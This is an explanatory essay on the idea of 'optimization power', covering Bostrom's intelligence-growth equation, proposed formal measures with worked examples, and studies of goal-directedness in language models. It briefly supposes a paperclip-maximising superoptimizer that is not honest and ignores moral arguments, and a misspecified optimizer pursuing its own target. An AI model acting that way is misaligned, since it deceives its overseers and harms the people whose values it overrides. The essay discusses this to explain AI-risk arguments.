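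"Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) used "optimization power" for the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, and replaced "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". A superoptimizer that aims to maximise paperclips would be very good at making them almost anywhere. The term doesn't imply that the machine will be honest about this, decide it has made enough, or listen to a moral argument, and the machine doesn't have to be sentient.

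This is close to the 2004 phrase in purpose, but the concept had changed. In 2008, Yudkowsky measured the optimization power behind a single outcome and reserved "intelligence" for efficiency across many domains. Muehlhauser and Helm made breadth part of optimization power itself. They also defined it in terms of goals, a word Yudkowsky had criticised as mentalistic. After discouraging readers from picturing the machine as a wise person, they compared it in their next section to a "Golem Genie", a literal-minded servant that enforces whatever moral principles it receives with enormous power and no common sense.

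Muehlhauser and Helm offered no formula. They accepted Shane Legg's informal definition of intelligence but considered his formal version only a first step, because it covers only programs that learn from rewards and ignores the physical limits on a machine's computing. A companion chapter of the same year suggested measuring optimization power over a standard range of environments, with a penalty for using resources. In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) shortened this to "optimization power divided by resources used", which he admitted was imprecise and which is nearly Yudkowsky's 2008 definition.

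### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how quickly a machine might go from human-level ability to far beyond it. He used this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes optimization power as the effort people or machines put into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard that is to do. Yudkowsky had used "optimization power" this way in 2008, when he wrote about the work natural selection does to produce better designs.

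The two meanings give very different numbers. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,024 random changes to a program each month and keeps the best. By the 2008 formula, a typical month's result is worth about 10 bits. If the laboratory doubles its staff and tests 2,048 changes, its optimization power in Bostrom's sense doubles, but the result is worth only 11 bits. If none of the possible changes makes a difference, all the outcomes are tied and the result is worth zero bits, but the laboratory's optimization power in Bostrom's sense stays the same because its effort does.

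In a blind search, each extra bit doubles the total number of tries needed. So if the laboratory measured its progress in bits, recalcitrance would double with every bit.

Bostrom expected the AI to contribute a growing share of the effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the total effort as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is its own contribution and β is everyone else's. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall pointed out that recalcitrance may rise as the system gets smarter, for example because it finds the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate.

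The table below uses invented numbers. Researchers contribute 10 units of effort, and the system adds 0.1 units for each point of intelligence. Recalcitrance either stays at 10 or starts at 10 and rises by 0.05 for each point of intelligence.

| Intelligence | Optimization power | Points gained per year, fixed recalcitrance | Points gained per year, rising recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
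| 1,000 | 110 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 101 | 2.0 |

At 100 points the system contributes as much as the researchers do. Bostrom called this the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. The reading-group guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5 percent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast.

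Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, which makes the equation hard to test. The guide finds surprisingly little relationship between government spending on renewable energy research, which rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979, and several measures of progress in the technology. A defender of the equation could answer that recalcitrance must have risen along with the funding, and nobody could check this because recalcitrance had not been measured separately. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a question posted on LessWrong, makes a similar complaint. It reports that every reference to the term in the index of Bostrom's book led only to the equation, and calls this "an empty definition". One reply defended optimization power as an informal concept that is better than "intelligence" as long as nobody takes it too literally.

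Benthall tried to estimate recalcitrance for one task, prediction. Once a machine applies Bayes' theorem perfectly and computes as fast as its hardware allows, it needs better hardware or data from outside to improve further. He concluded that improvement by self-modification alone is limited. That is true, but his argument doesn't establish how far a given machine is from those limits, and he conceded that it was not decisive.

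### Fred and the larger diamond

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) and a collaborator tried to repair the 2008 formula. They hoped to make optimization measurable, as Claude Shannon's theory had made the vague idea of information measurable in bits. Like Yudkowsky, they weighted outcomes by how likely each would be without optimization, and they called these probabilities the default distribution. They also scored each action by averaging over its possible results.

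The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it gives the same result whether the second-best outcome is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. Suppose Fred may end up with no diamond, a small one or a slightly larger one, worth 0, 3 and 4 to him. If he does nothing, each outcome has a 1 in 3 chance. Under the 2008 formula, the larger diamond scores 1.58 bits, the small one 0.58 and no diamond zero. The last column of the table shows a later proposal, discussed below.

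| What Fred does | Expected utility | Average bits, 2008 formula | Garrabrant's measure, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the small diamond for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Takes an even chance of the larger diamond or none | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

The 2008 formula puts Fred's options in exactly the reverse of the right order, and gives him 0.72 bits for doing nothing. The collaborators used the same utilities, though not the diamonds, in a sequel that August. There they set out six formal requirements for a better measure:

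- A tiny change in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should make no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility should make no difference either.
- An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score higher.
- If Fred flips a coin to choose between two actions, the score should be the average of their two scores.

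The second and third requirements are included because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Yudkowsky's formula meets these two and the last one, but fails the rest.

They also wanted the measure to offer insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly. They proved that any measure meeting all six formal requirements is just expected utility, shifted so that doing nothing scores zero and then rescaled. For example, subtracting 2.33 from each of Fred's expected utilities and dividing by 4 gives 0.17 for the small diamond and −0.08 for the gamble. The order is now right, but Fred learns nothing he didn't know from the expected utilities. They took the result as moderately strong evidence that no good measure exists, but not as proof, since a cleverer way of rescaling might still be useful.

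Several other proposals fail for simpler reasons. Alex Altair had suggested comparing the gain in expected utility with its default level. Fred's small diamond would then score 0.29, but adding 10 to all his utilities would reduce that to 0.05. John Wentworth's method converts extra utility directly into bits, so doubling the utilities doubles the score.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* had also tried measuring utilities from the worst outcome, which gives the larger diamond a score of 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening changes this score, though it shouldn't, because Fred's situation is the same. The post claims that a bad enough catastrophe pushes the score toward zero, but by the formula in the sequel, the score rises to 1.58, the same as in 2008.

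Scott Garrabrant's proposal did best. It starts with a "disturbance", a measure in bits of how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default, for better or worse. An action's optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as high an expected utility. For the small diamond, the smallest disturbance that reaches an expected utility of 3 changes the chances of no diamond, a small one and a larger one to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Fred therefore gets 0.14 bits, and the rest of the disturbance he caused was wasted. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, based on the smallest change that would undo the loss.

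Garrabrant's measure meets every formal requirement except the one about coin flips. If Fred flips a coin between doing nothing and taking the small diamond, he scores about 0.03 bits, less than half the average of 0.07. As a result, the measure can only score a set of probabilities, not a single outcome. Yudkowsky could score a finished Corolla by how improbable it was, but Garrabrant's measure also needs the probabilities of whatever else the car's designers might have produced.

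The measure still depends on the default distribution. A commenter on the first post imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but if every possible world counts equally, the first scores vastly more. The commenter thought finding the right default was "the entire problem". If the default is pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best possible world is worth only 1 bit.

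### Power as a dial

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) also starts from a default distribution, but treats "optimizing power" as a parameter that a theorist can set. Its Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies the chance of each state by a factor that grows exponentially with the state's value and the optimizing power. Suppose four equally likely states, A to D, have values of 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. With the power set to 1, the chance of C rises from 25 percent to about 32 percent, and the chance of D rises to about 52 percent. With the power set to 10, the chance of D is more than 99 percent and the chance of C is close to zero.

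The paper proves that as an optimizer's power increases without limit, the chance of an outcome scoring below any given level short of the maximum falls to zero. Outcomes are scored by the optimizer's own target, so if that target differs slightly from what people value, they get whatever the highest-scoring states contain. This puts Yudkowsky's smiley-face example into mathematical form, but it doesn't show whether any real machine behaves like the Boltzmann optimizer, or how much optimization power such a machine would have.

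### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky later explained the idea without measuring optimization power in bits. In their 2025 book, he and Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, compares this to the way physicists talk about engines. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion.

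The supplement explains that predictions can be scored objectively, by the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If there is an 80 percent chance that the sky is blue, a forecaster who says 80 percent loses 0.72 bits on average, while one who says 99 percent loses 1.34. Good predictors therefore tend to agree. But skill at steering doesn't determine the destination, so two equally skilled generals can want opposite outcomes.

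Steering is the old idea of squeezing the future into a narrow region. The chess program Stockfish does this when it brings game after game to checkmate, whatever its human opponent tries. As with the 2008 formula, an observer has to know a system's goal before judging how well it steers. The supplement also serves the same purpose as the terminology alert, telling readers to think of prediction and steering rather than "artificial consciousness" or "artificial human-ishness".

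*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, accused the book of "a linguistic sleight of hand" that puts its conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The definition alone doesn't imply disaster. Stockfish steers a chessboard better than any human without hurting anyone, so the argument also needs reasons to think a superintelligence would steer toward a terrible outcome. But the criticism is fair if readers take "steering" to mean that the machine pursues a single outcome everywhere, regardless of the consequences, because the definition doesn't establish that either.

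### Measuring real systems

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal explains what an agent does, rather than how rare an outcome is. For every level of success the agent could have, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. Then they take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the agent. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the left. It scores 1 bit if it always goes left, 0.19 bits if it goes left three times out of four, and zero if it picks at random. The aim is to measure how likely it is that the agent succeeded by accident.

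*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that definitions based on behaviour don't distinguish pursuing a goal from being able to reach it. If the cheese is out of reach, every route is equally good, and a mouse searching for it looks like one wandering around. Without a further condition, any agent would count as pursuing everything it can't affect. The 2024 measure avoids this by giving the mouse zero when there is no cheese, but a mouse that is searching then gets zero too.

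*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related measure to real language models. It separates what a model can do from how fully the model uses that ability in pursuit of a larger goal. In a hypothetical example, a model finds the cheapest of ten flights 95 percent of the time when that is its only task, but only 70 percent of the time when it is planning a whole trip, so it isn't fully using its ability. Across four main tasks, most of the models were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

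That result is from April 2025, so it doesn't describe the newest models. The paper also attributes the gap to unwillingness, the kind of word Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A model might do worse on the longer task for another reason, such as losing track of the details. The score also doesn't measure optimization power, since a weak model that always does its best would score as fully goal-directed. No published measurement of a real AI system's optimization power in bits has been found so far.

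METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed a measure closer to Bostrom's use of the term. Its "expenditure horizon" compares how much a solution improves with more spending on an AI agent to how much further it would improve with similar spending on human workers. METR chose problems that people have already worked on extensively, so the easy gains are gone. It also uses a continuous score instead of pass or fail, so it can tell two models apart with fewer tests. This measures effort in money, and the slope of each curve of improvement against spending shows how much improvement the next dollar buys.
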